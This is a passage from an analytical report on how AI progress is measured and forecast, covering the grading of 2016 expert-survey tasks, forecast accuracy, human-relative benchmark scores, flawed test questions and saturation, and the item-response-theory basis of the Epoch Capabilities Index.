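**The 5 km race.** The winning robot in Beijing ran the half-marathon, just over 21 km, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds on 19 April 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) confirms that it navigated autonomously and gives the human record as 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Nobody seems to have timed the robot separately over 5 km, but its overall time implies that it ran 5 km faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. If the course is divided into four stretches of 5 km and a remainder of about 1.1 km, the robot must have covered at least one stretch in 12 minutes and 37 seconds or less, even if the remainder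 took no time.

The Associated Press reports that two more self-navigating Honor robots also beat the human record, finishing in about 51 and 53 minutes, so the result wasn't a single lucky run. Other entrants did worse, and one fell at the start line, but this doesn't count against the ruling because the survey is about what the best-resourced developers can do.

A strict grader could still object that the task is to beat the fastest runners in a race, and no such race over 5 km took place. In Beijing, 12,000 people ran at the same event, but on a parallel track to avoid collisions (The Express Tribune, 2026). The task remains undone if only the exact event counts, but it's hard to see what such a race would add under the survey's definition of feasible.

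The evidence on the Putnam competition is indirect, since it comes from other tests. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school students. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that several AI systems got the maximum score of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, a high-school student's view of the contest world, Bradford (2026) likewise finds "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO" and that it would win the highest honours at similar contests.

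The Putnam is for university students and covers more advanced topics, so a perfect Olympiad score isn't quite enough evidence. The results from First Proof provide most of the rest. Its October problems came from current research in fields ranging from topology to statistics, and ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten without human input. Such a system is very likely to match the best Putnam entrants, who rarely get full marks themselves. The inference would fail only if something about the contest, such as its time limit, gave machines unusual trouble, and the Olympiad has a time limit too.

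**Publishable theorems.** The system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that the top journals of 2016 would have published, and it must also think up the theorems. AI clearly meets most of these requirements. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified, according to Planned Obsolescence. In October, OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*, so AI clearly does this routinely. The First Proof test supports "autonomously", since each system had 24 hours and no human help.

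The doubt is about who thinks up the theorems. First Proof supplied its problems, and mathematicians had already asked the open questions that AI has settled. Bradford mentions one well-known problem that AI solved only after a former Olympiad gold medallist prompted it. A system working on such problems will usually have to invent intermediate theorems, so one could argue that it already generates what it proves. But if the condition means that the machine must decide for itself which new statement deserves a paper, these results don't show that a machine has done so. A grader who considers this part minor would count the task as done.

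Deciding whether a robot can fold laundry as well as shop employees would require a timed comparison on the same mixed pile of clothes. A company's video of its robot folding doesn't show how fast the median employee folds or how many failed attempts the company cut.

The Top 40 task has a hypothetical criterion: the song must be "good enough to reach the US Top 40". A song's place in the charts depends on promotion and the performer's following as well as on the music, so a machine-made song could chart as a curiosity while an equally good one fails to chart. The machine must also output the complete song as an audio file, so a grader would have to find out whether a person wrote the lyrics, re-recorded the vocals or chose the best of several hundred attempts.

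DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019. The 2016 task requires playing from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar didn't do, and it hadn't shown that it could beat the very best players half the time. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether a leading lab could close both gaps within a year, because the lab has moved on to other work.

A lab could easily test Angry Birds by giving a current model and the best human players the same newly designed levels and publishing the scores. Until someone does, a verdict of "not met" would mostly mean that nobody has been interested enough to run the test.

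### Ten tasks set in January 2026

In January 2026, Cotra tried to avoid these problems by writing better task descriptions. She posted ten tasks on Planned Obsolescence with a deadline of 31 December. She chose five that AI couldn't yet do but had about an 80% chance of doing by the deadline, and five harder ones that it probably still wouldn't be able to do. She scored them early, in August.

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | August verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | August verdict |
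|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not met |
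| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The January descriptions are more careful than most of the 2016 ones. For the birthday party, which has about 20 guests, the AI has to find a date, write the invitations, keep track of replies, and order food, a cake and decorations while staying within a budget and meeting everyone's dietary restrictions. Several tasks specify how much help the surrounding software may give. Where cost was in doubt, Cotra allowed the AI to spend about as much on computing as a person would be paid for the same job.

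None of this settled whether an AI had organised the party. Cotra asked two AI models to help with the scoring. Anthropic's Fable answered that an AI had probably organised such a party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while OpenAI's Sol answered that the task was probably still undone. She leaned towards Sol's answer, but noted in Planned Obsolescence that an AI might manage the whole party if somebody took more trouble over the setup, and spent more on computing, than a child's party is worth. Her final verdict was "unclear". The task was described well enough, but it also needed a rule about evidence, because few people hand a real party to an AI and publish the result.

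Cotra was more willing to infer success on the visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how a story continues. The models cited games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had intervened in most of them more than the task allows, but she thought a good general-purpose setup could probably produce a qualifying game, so she counted the task as probably met. She could arguably have judged the party task the same way, since she remarks that every component seems to be there.

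The comparison with people was debatable even on a task that Cotra counted as done. In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks isn't far off a typical ten-year-old's time. To strengthen the case, she also compared the computation used, with a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each word fragment that the model processes. On that measure the model is far more efficient. This may well be the fairer comparison, but it wasn't in the January description.

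The standard for one task, playing the card game Slay the Spire 2, also changed. In January it was the win rate of "a top player". In August it was the win rate of a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is presumably lower. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the best evidence showed AI falling well short of both standards, but it could have if the result had been closer. In one project, AI agents using software built specially for the game won six of ten games at the basic difficulty level and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

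One task is to write, "from scratch", a mathematics paper that could appear in a leading journal or conference. After a summer of AI-made proofs, Cotra assumed that AI had done this and said so online. Several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she set the task, so she judged it "ambiguous" but "beaten in spirit". She added in a footnote that weak writing might keep AI from completing it by the end of the year.

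The October results supported both sides. First Proof reported that exposition was still generally weak, and that even for ProofCouncil about a third of responses had negative average scores. OpenAI's 722 papers are strong evidence about the mathematics, but they would settle Cotra's task only if an AI had also written at least one paper of the required standard without help. One acceptance by a top journal, with a record of who wrote what, would be enough, but journals often take more than a year to decide and the forecast's deadline is 31 December.

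## Expected dates as a measure of difficulty

Knowing that AI has done a task does not show how hard the task was. Folding a shirt, transcribing speech and proving a theorem have no common unit of difficulty, and a count of finished tasks gives each the same weight. The simplest way to rank them is to ask experts when each will become feasible for AI, then treat a later date as a sign of greater difficulty. This works for any task that someone can describe, even one that no machine has attempted, and the AI Impacts surveys had already collected these dates.

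Expected dates don't measure difficulty alone. An expert might give a task a late date because it is hard or because few people are likely to work on it. The survey told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to spend the last year on the task, but progress before then still depends on how much research people do.

### How the question changes the order

The 2016 survey asked some respondents for dates and others for probabilities. AI Impacts published the median answers:

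| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot recognition | 4.5, 8 and 20 | 25%, 60% and 90% |
| Transcription | 5, 10 and 20 | 65%, 95% and 99% |
| Reading aloud | 5, 10 and 15 | 50%, 90% and 99% |

One-shot recognition is the easiest of the three tasks when they are ranked by the year of a 50% chance, but clearly the hardest when they are ranked by the chance within 10 years. The answers also conflict directly, because a 50% chance within 8 years implies at least a 50% chance within 10, and the respondents asked about 10 years gave it 25%.

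Some of this may be chance, because the 32 respondents on the one-shot task were split between the two forms of the question, so each median comes from about 16 answers. But similar reversals occur elsewhere on the list. For example, one task is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. It is the thirteenth easiest of the 32 tasks when ranked by the time until a 50% chance of success (8.5 years), but the fourth hardest when ranked by the chance of success within 10 years (10%).

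The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.55 across the whole list, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. They agree much more at the extremes than in the middle. Poker, StarCraft and Angry Birds are among the easiest tasks in both, and the best-selling novel, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems are the three hardest in both. The middle is less stable partly because respondents liked round numbers. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median year for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away, so this form of the question can't rank those tasks against each other.

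Levermore disputed AI Impacts' finding that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for a chance by a fixed year. He checked ten tasks and counted five with later forecasts, three with the same and two with earlier ones. One of the five, transcription, belongs with the earlier ones, since 65% is more than 50%. Among the 15 tasks with a date exactly ten years away, the ten-year chance was below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The tendency towards later forecasts is stronger among the 13 tasks with nearer dates, nearly all of which got a lower ten-year chance than those dates imply. AI Impacts is therefore right about the general tendency, but it affects some tasks more than others, so it changes the order of the tasks as well as their dates.

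Dates from different groups of questions are even harder to compare. The survey also asked when machines could take over whole occupations. AI Impacts warns against reading a chart of the results as showing that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics, because the chart compared the occupation of AI researcher with the narrower task of proving theorems. One would expect an occupation to take longer to automate than a similar-sounding task.

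Fitting curves to the answers and combining them also requires judgement, as Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Different choices can make forecasts appear to shift between surveys. For theorem proving, Alexander gives the expected year in the 2022 survey as 2037, while Grace and colleagues put it 22 years after the 2023 survey, in 2045. Alexander apparently used the median answer to one form of the question, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged fitted curves from both forms. When Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys using a single form, the forecast had hardly moved.

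### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Forecasters commonly check probabilities against events with the Brier score. If pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for n events is

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is always completely confident in the right answer scores zero, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives three tasks chances of 80%, 50% and 10%, and only the first is achieved, the errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.01, which average to a score of 0.10. Swapping the chances for the first and third tasks would leave the expected number of successes the same but raise the score to 0.57, because the score depends on which tasks the forecaster expects to be achieved as well as how many.

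Levermore scored the 2016 experts against his own verdicts of February 2023. He used only the answers that gave a year for each probability. His cut-off was 5.5 years after the survey, and he rounded each task's probability down to the last level the experts' forecast had reached by then. For example, they gave transcription a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, so it counted as 10%. Tasks that hadn't reached 10% also counted as 10%.

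The experts' score was 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. It rose to 0.27 when he instead made every date 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times nearer. He concluded that the experts were fairly accurate about the overall pace and slightly informative about which areas would move fastest.

There is reasonably good evidence that the experts predicted the overall pace well. By Levermore's estimate, they expected about nine tasks to be done, and ten were. The evidence that they predicted the order well is much weaker, because he shuffled the forecasts only once and that shuffle happened to score poorly. Under his scoring rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. A forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance, which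 also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.216, slightly worse than the experts' unrounded score of 0.213.

Levermore thought his rounding treated the experts unfairly, but it made little difference. Drawing a straight line between the experts' dates and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives a score of 0.216. The small number of tasks is a more serious limitation. The experts gave only eight of them a chance of 50% or more, so a few verdicts could change the result considerably.

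The errors follow a pattern. Levermore notes that AI had advanced faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Of the seven tasks that Levermore scored at 50%, AI had achieved grouping images, sorting lists and answering factoid questions, but not StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes or folding laundry. It had also achieved six tasks despite a score of 10%, and most of those involved writing text or code. This pattern is a problem for using the dates as difficulty ratings, because it makes games and robotics tasks look too easy and text and coding tasks look too hard.

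### The 2022 forecasts

Alexander also thought that the 2016 experts had done well. By his count, AI achieved six tasks earlier than they expected and six later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range they had given. Respondents to the 2022 survey did far worse. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how it was calculated.

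Respondents also predicted that AI would take years to do tasks it had already done. Alexander's judges dated the poker task to 2019, but the experts surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2027. The experts expected AI to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code in 2025, though the judges thought it had done both in 2021.

One possible explanation is that researchers who saw a solved problem on a list of future achievements may have reasonably assumed the question was about something harder. Alexander checked this with five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents couldn't have recognised these as already done, yet they placed them 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years away. Confusion over finished tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation.

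Respondents may also have read the tasks more strictly than the judges did. Two of the five tasks require AI to answer questions better than an expert with internet access, and some people would say that the first version of ChatGPT didn't do this because it often invented facts. On that reading, the experts' dates were less wrong than they look. A stricter reading explains little of the error on poker, however, because a program had already beaten champions.

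Alexander's main explanation is habit. He cites Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. People asked about an unfamiliar task may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something moderately hard, without working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022 the median expected date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if everyone had kept giving the same date. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so any such habit must be common among researchers.

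However, even a perfectly consistent forecaster would produce some of that delay. Suppose someone in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of doing a task within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20, so that the even-chance date was 2026. If AI still hadn't done the task by 2022, that would rule out the early dates and move the even-chance date to about 2028. The date can therefore slip by two years without the forecaster changing their mind or being biased. Those who answered in 2022 had also seen six more years of research, which could have moved the date in either direction.

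The most common answer also changed, from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, so for many tasks the expected date moved only from 2026 to 2027. Sixteen of the 32 tasks have 2027 as their expected year in Alexander's table of the 2022 results. They include the Putnam competition, all three of this report's main examples, and poker, which AI had already mastered. With half the tasks tied, the dates are a poor measure of relative difficulty, and the ties alone would keep the correlation low.

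The good score for 2016 and the poor correlation for 2022 are compatible. Levermore's result depends mostly on the number of tasks the experts expected by early 2023, and that number was nearly right. Alexander's correlation depends only on the order of the tasks, and the 2016 order wasn't much better than random either. Researchers may also tend to place moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, which could have helped them in the first survey and hurt them in the second. Such forecasts look accurate when the tasks take about that long, and foolish when a system released three months later can do several of them.

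The 2023 survey had far more respondents, but most individual dates still moved too little to distinguish from chance. Grace and colleagues report that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. When they tested each task separately in one form of the question, the change was statistically significant for seven, including transcription but not one-shot recognition or reading aloud. They caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, with no known skill at forecasting. Individual answers also varied so widely that few could be close to the truth, although the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate.

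### The order by December 2026

The ten-year forecasts made in 2016 reached their target date in mid-2026. The table shows the tasks the previous section examined from both ends of the 2016 order, and the 5 km race from the middle. The expected wait is the number of years until a task has a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Task | Expected wait in 2016 | Expected wait in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
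|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 4 years | 2 years | No recent evidence |
| StarCraft | 5 years | 3 years | No recent evidence |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 years | 5 years | No recent evidence |
| 5 km race | 10 years | 10 years | Met |
| Putnam competition | 35 years | 5 years | Met, by inference |
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | 15 years | Unclear on one condition |

Experts in 2016 thought that theorem proving would take longer than any other task. AI now routinely proves theorems of the required standard, and the only doubt is whether it also chooses them. If it does, a task they expected to take 50 years took ten. They hadn't ruled this out, since they gave it a 10% chance by 2026 in one form of the question and 5% in the other. They were further off on the Putnam competition, where they didn't expect even a 10% chance of success until 2031.

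The 2022 survey predicted AI's progress on the Putnam much better than its reputation suggests. Its respondents cut the expected wait from 35 years to 5, which put the date at 2027, and AI seems to have reached that level by 2026. Alexander couldn't have known this when he graded the survey in 2023. The same respondents still expected the running robot to take ten years, until 2032, which was about six years too late.

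Experts remained too cautious about mathematics even after that. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the longest expected wait for any of the 39 tasks was 27 years, for solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

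Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The 2016 experts seem to have assumed something similar, since they expected publishable theorems 15 years after the Putnam, a contest whose problems have known solutions. In practice, AI reached the two milestones close together.

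The tasks ranked easiest are harder to assess. Laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds all look overdue, which suggests that experts underrated their difficulty, but leading labs may not have attempted some of them. It is safer to say that experts greatly overrated the difficulty of mathematics than that they underrated the difficulty of games.

A full grading in 2026 could also show whether asking for chances or for dates gives better forecasts. The median chances within ten years add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks. The median dates imply about 18, if one again draws straight lines between them. Levermore's ten tasks, the race and the Putnam already bring the total to 12, and nobody has recently graded most of the others. The true total is therefore probably above 13, which would suggest that asking for dates works better.

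### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid some of these problems, because the organiser can state the current score, set a deadline and look up the result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, where the survey gave them.

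| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

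Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. Forecasters also correctly expected OSWorld and Cybench to rise most among the four percentage scores, though they underestimated both. They predicted relative progress better than respondents to either of the task surveys did. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, from recent scores. They had also sought out a survey about AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

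The low median forecast for Cybench reflected forecasters' views about what labs would report as well as how difficult the benchmark was. Some thought that labs would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at security competitions might attract scrutiny as a dangerous one. Others judged the benchmark hard and didn't extrapolate from its past scores.

Forecasts made further ahead have been much too cautious. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) took part in a tournament on global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists gave an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025,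 the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

A later panel of experts for the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake, which became clear sooner. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that between 20 November and 20 December 2025 the median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 2026 forecast amounted to about two. The leading models before it had solved one each and three between them. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but the jump in ability was smaller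 than the percentages suggest.

Todd found the same caution in most forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two main reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%, although scores tend to double at a steady rate in the early stages of a benchmark.

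The first survey's organisers had hoped to learn from near-term tasks which experts to trust about the distant future, but so far this hasn't worked. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks by 2100. In the survey of 2025 scores, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A forecaster's record on benchmarks may therefore be a reason to trust their next benchmark forecast, but it doesn't yet help to choose between forecasts of HLMI in 2030 and in 2060.

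## Putting different test scores on one scale

Test scores record what AI systems have done, so using them avoids the guesswork in experts' predicted dates. But a score means little outside its own test. A system that transcribes 95% of words correctly may be further from human level than one that solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems. To make scores comparable, researchers mainly either compare each score with people's scores on the same test or use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together.

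### Scoring against people

A human-relative score gives the share of the distance between a starting point and human performance that a system has covered:

(system score − starting score) / (human score − starting score)

The starting score can come from random guessing or an early system. A result of 0% means no progress, and 100% means the system matches human performance.

Suppose a spelling test and a reading test have 100 questions each. On both, the starting system gets 20 right, people get 80, and a new system gets 50. The new system scores (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 50%, on each. But it may be much closer to matching people on the spelling test. The 30 more spelling questions it needs may be barely harder than those it can already answer, so a slightly better system would get them all. The 30 more reading questions may require it to follow the plot of a whole novel when it can only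 follow a page.

The result also depends on the starting system and on which people set the bar:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting system, typical people | (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) | 50% |
| Later starting system, which got 40 right | (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) | 25% |
| Original starting system, experts who get 95 right | (50 − 20) / (95 − 20) | 40% |

The choice of people matters just as much with real data. On the CallHome telephone calls, IBM's 2017 system had a word error rate of 10.3%, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's professional transcribers and 6.8% for IBM's best transcriber. If the starting system had an error rate of 20%, IBM's system would score 111% against Microsoft's transcribers and 73% against IBM's best transcriber.

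A familiar chart uses scores of this kind to draw a line for each benchmark, climbing towards a horizontal line marked as the human baseline. The version in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, covers 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. It shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human score, without subtracting a starting score. On a four-option test where people get 90% right, a program that guesses would therefore appear at 28%, as if it had covered over a quarter of the distance to the human baseline.

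By 2025 the lines for image classification, language understanding and general knowledge had met or passed the baseline, while those for repairing software and using a computer were still below it. Stanford HAI reports that performance on the software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year. The second figure presumably means close to the human baseline, not that AI fixed nearly every fault, because the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

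On OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, small choices can decide whether AI's line crosses the human baseline. The AI Index gives AI's best accuracy as 66.3%, within six percentage points of people's. The forecasting survey in the previous section recorded a best score of 72.6% for the end of 2025, which would put AI level with the same people or slightly ahead.

### Faulty questions and saturation

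If a test's answer key has mistakes, a system that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. With 10 wrong official answers out of 100, it will score about 90%. A system that scores 97% must have given at least seven of the wrong answers, which suggests that it has seen the key. Above 90%, a higher score is therefore no longer a sign of greater ability.

A much-quoted figure may overstate how common such faults are. The AI Index cites a review of nine benchmarks with rates of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. But its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that prove to be faulty. Any share of 50 questions is an even percentage, so the chart's values of 9%, 23% and 31% would be impossible as percentages, though they would make sense as counts. Also,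 42 out of 50 is 84%, the best precision that the AI Index quotes for the reviewers' method. If the numbers are counts, the reviewers found 42 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious in GSM8K. The GSM8K test has more than a thousand questions, so its overall fault rate could be only a few per cent.

The reviewers first look for suspicious patterns in models' answers, such as strong models tending to miss a question that weak ones tend to get right. An expert then checks the question. In its account of the research, Stanford University (2025) warns that faulty questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

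Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of announcements by Epoch AI. Errors this common do more damage to a human-relative score, which uses the size of each score, than to a ranking. Epoch AI has since begun to grade other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of the eight it examined in October, one passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge.

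The way a tester runs a benchmark adds further uncertainty. The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. A gap of a few points between two models can therefore come from differences in how testers ran the benchmark.

Even a faultless test stops being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI explains that a test can't distinguish a very good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%, or a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%. It also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in September 2026, reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, which leaves better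 models little or no room to score higher.

Saturation is the main reason for wanting a common scale. If each test is informative for only a year or two, measuring progress over ten years means joining many tests end to end and knowing how much harder each one is than the last.

### Item response theory

Educational testers faced a similar problem when they had to compare students who had taken different exams. Their solution was item response theory, or IRT, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together from who got what right. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

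P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one unit below has a 27% chance.

The same formula can describe a whole test if P is the expected score. Suppose model A took only test X and scored 73%, while model B took only test Y and scored 62%. Model C took both, scoring 50% on X and 27% on Y. Let every discrimination be 1 and C's ability be 0.

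C's 50% on X puts the difficulty of X at 0. Its 27% on Y puts its ability one unit below the difficulty of Y, which is therefore 1. A's 73% on X puts A one unit above X, at 1. B's 62% on Y puts B half a unit above Y, at 1.5. B is therefore more able than A, and scored lower because it took a harder test. The estimates also give predictions that someone could check, such as a score of about 82% for B on X.

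Shared questions can link two tests, just as a shared model can. If X and Y had twenty questions in common, A and B would both have answered them, and their results on those twenty would show how far apart the two models are. The remaining questions on each test could then be placed on the same scale.

The example is weak because it assumes the discriminations. If Y's discrimination were 0.5 instead of 1, C's score of 27% would put Y's difficulty at 2, and B's score of 62% would put B's ability at 3, twice the earlier estimate. With only one shared model, we can't tell which discrimination is right, because its score fits both. We need several shared models of different ability to see how steeply scores rise with ability.

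### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applied this idea to language models on a large scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers helped to write. The paper combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so more than four-fifths were missing. The team left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have linked the tests too weakly.

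The team used average scores on whole benchmarks, since results on single questions often aren't available. They then adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope (the equivalent of discrimination) to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. One drawback of using averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

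The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between ability and difficulty matter. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark, a test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

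The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best fit. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

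Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does using the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a benchmark that tests machine learning on unusual problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

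The steeper test distinguishes well between models near its level but saturates sooner. By these curves, a model at 169 would score about 87% on WeirdML and a model at 174 about 91%. On ARC-AGI, both would score above 99%, less than half a percentage point apart.

AI may reach human level on the two tests at different times, even though they are equally difficult. If people scored 80% on each, a model would need an index value of about 163 to match them on WeirdML but only 152 on ARC-AGI. The difficulty of a human-level milestone therefore depends on the human score as well as on the test.

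### The pace of progress on the index

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly 13 points a year on the public scale, or about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit did not use dates, so the method did not force the scores to rise steadily.

The rate seemed to increase. When the team fitted two straight lines to the record, the break fell in April 2024. The rate was 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after, or 1.95 times as high, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so the result needed other evidence to support it.

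More data has strengthened the case that progress has sped up. Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The statistician who now manages the index calls the evidence "pretty conclusive" in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026).

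Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in early November 2026, at 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. The September trend line, extended to mid-November, gives about 168 for the next leading model, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that one data point can't show whether AI's contribution to AI research has begun to speed up progress.

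### One ability or several

The index gives each model a single ability score, although models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the overall index with versions that use only the benchmarks from one field. Astra led overall with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, and scored 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. The overall score would have misled a developer choosing between them for programming.

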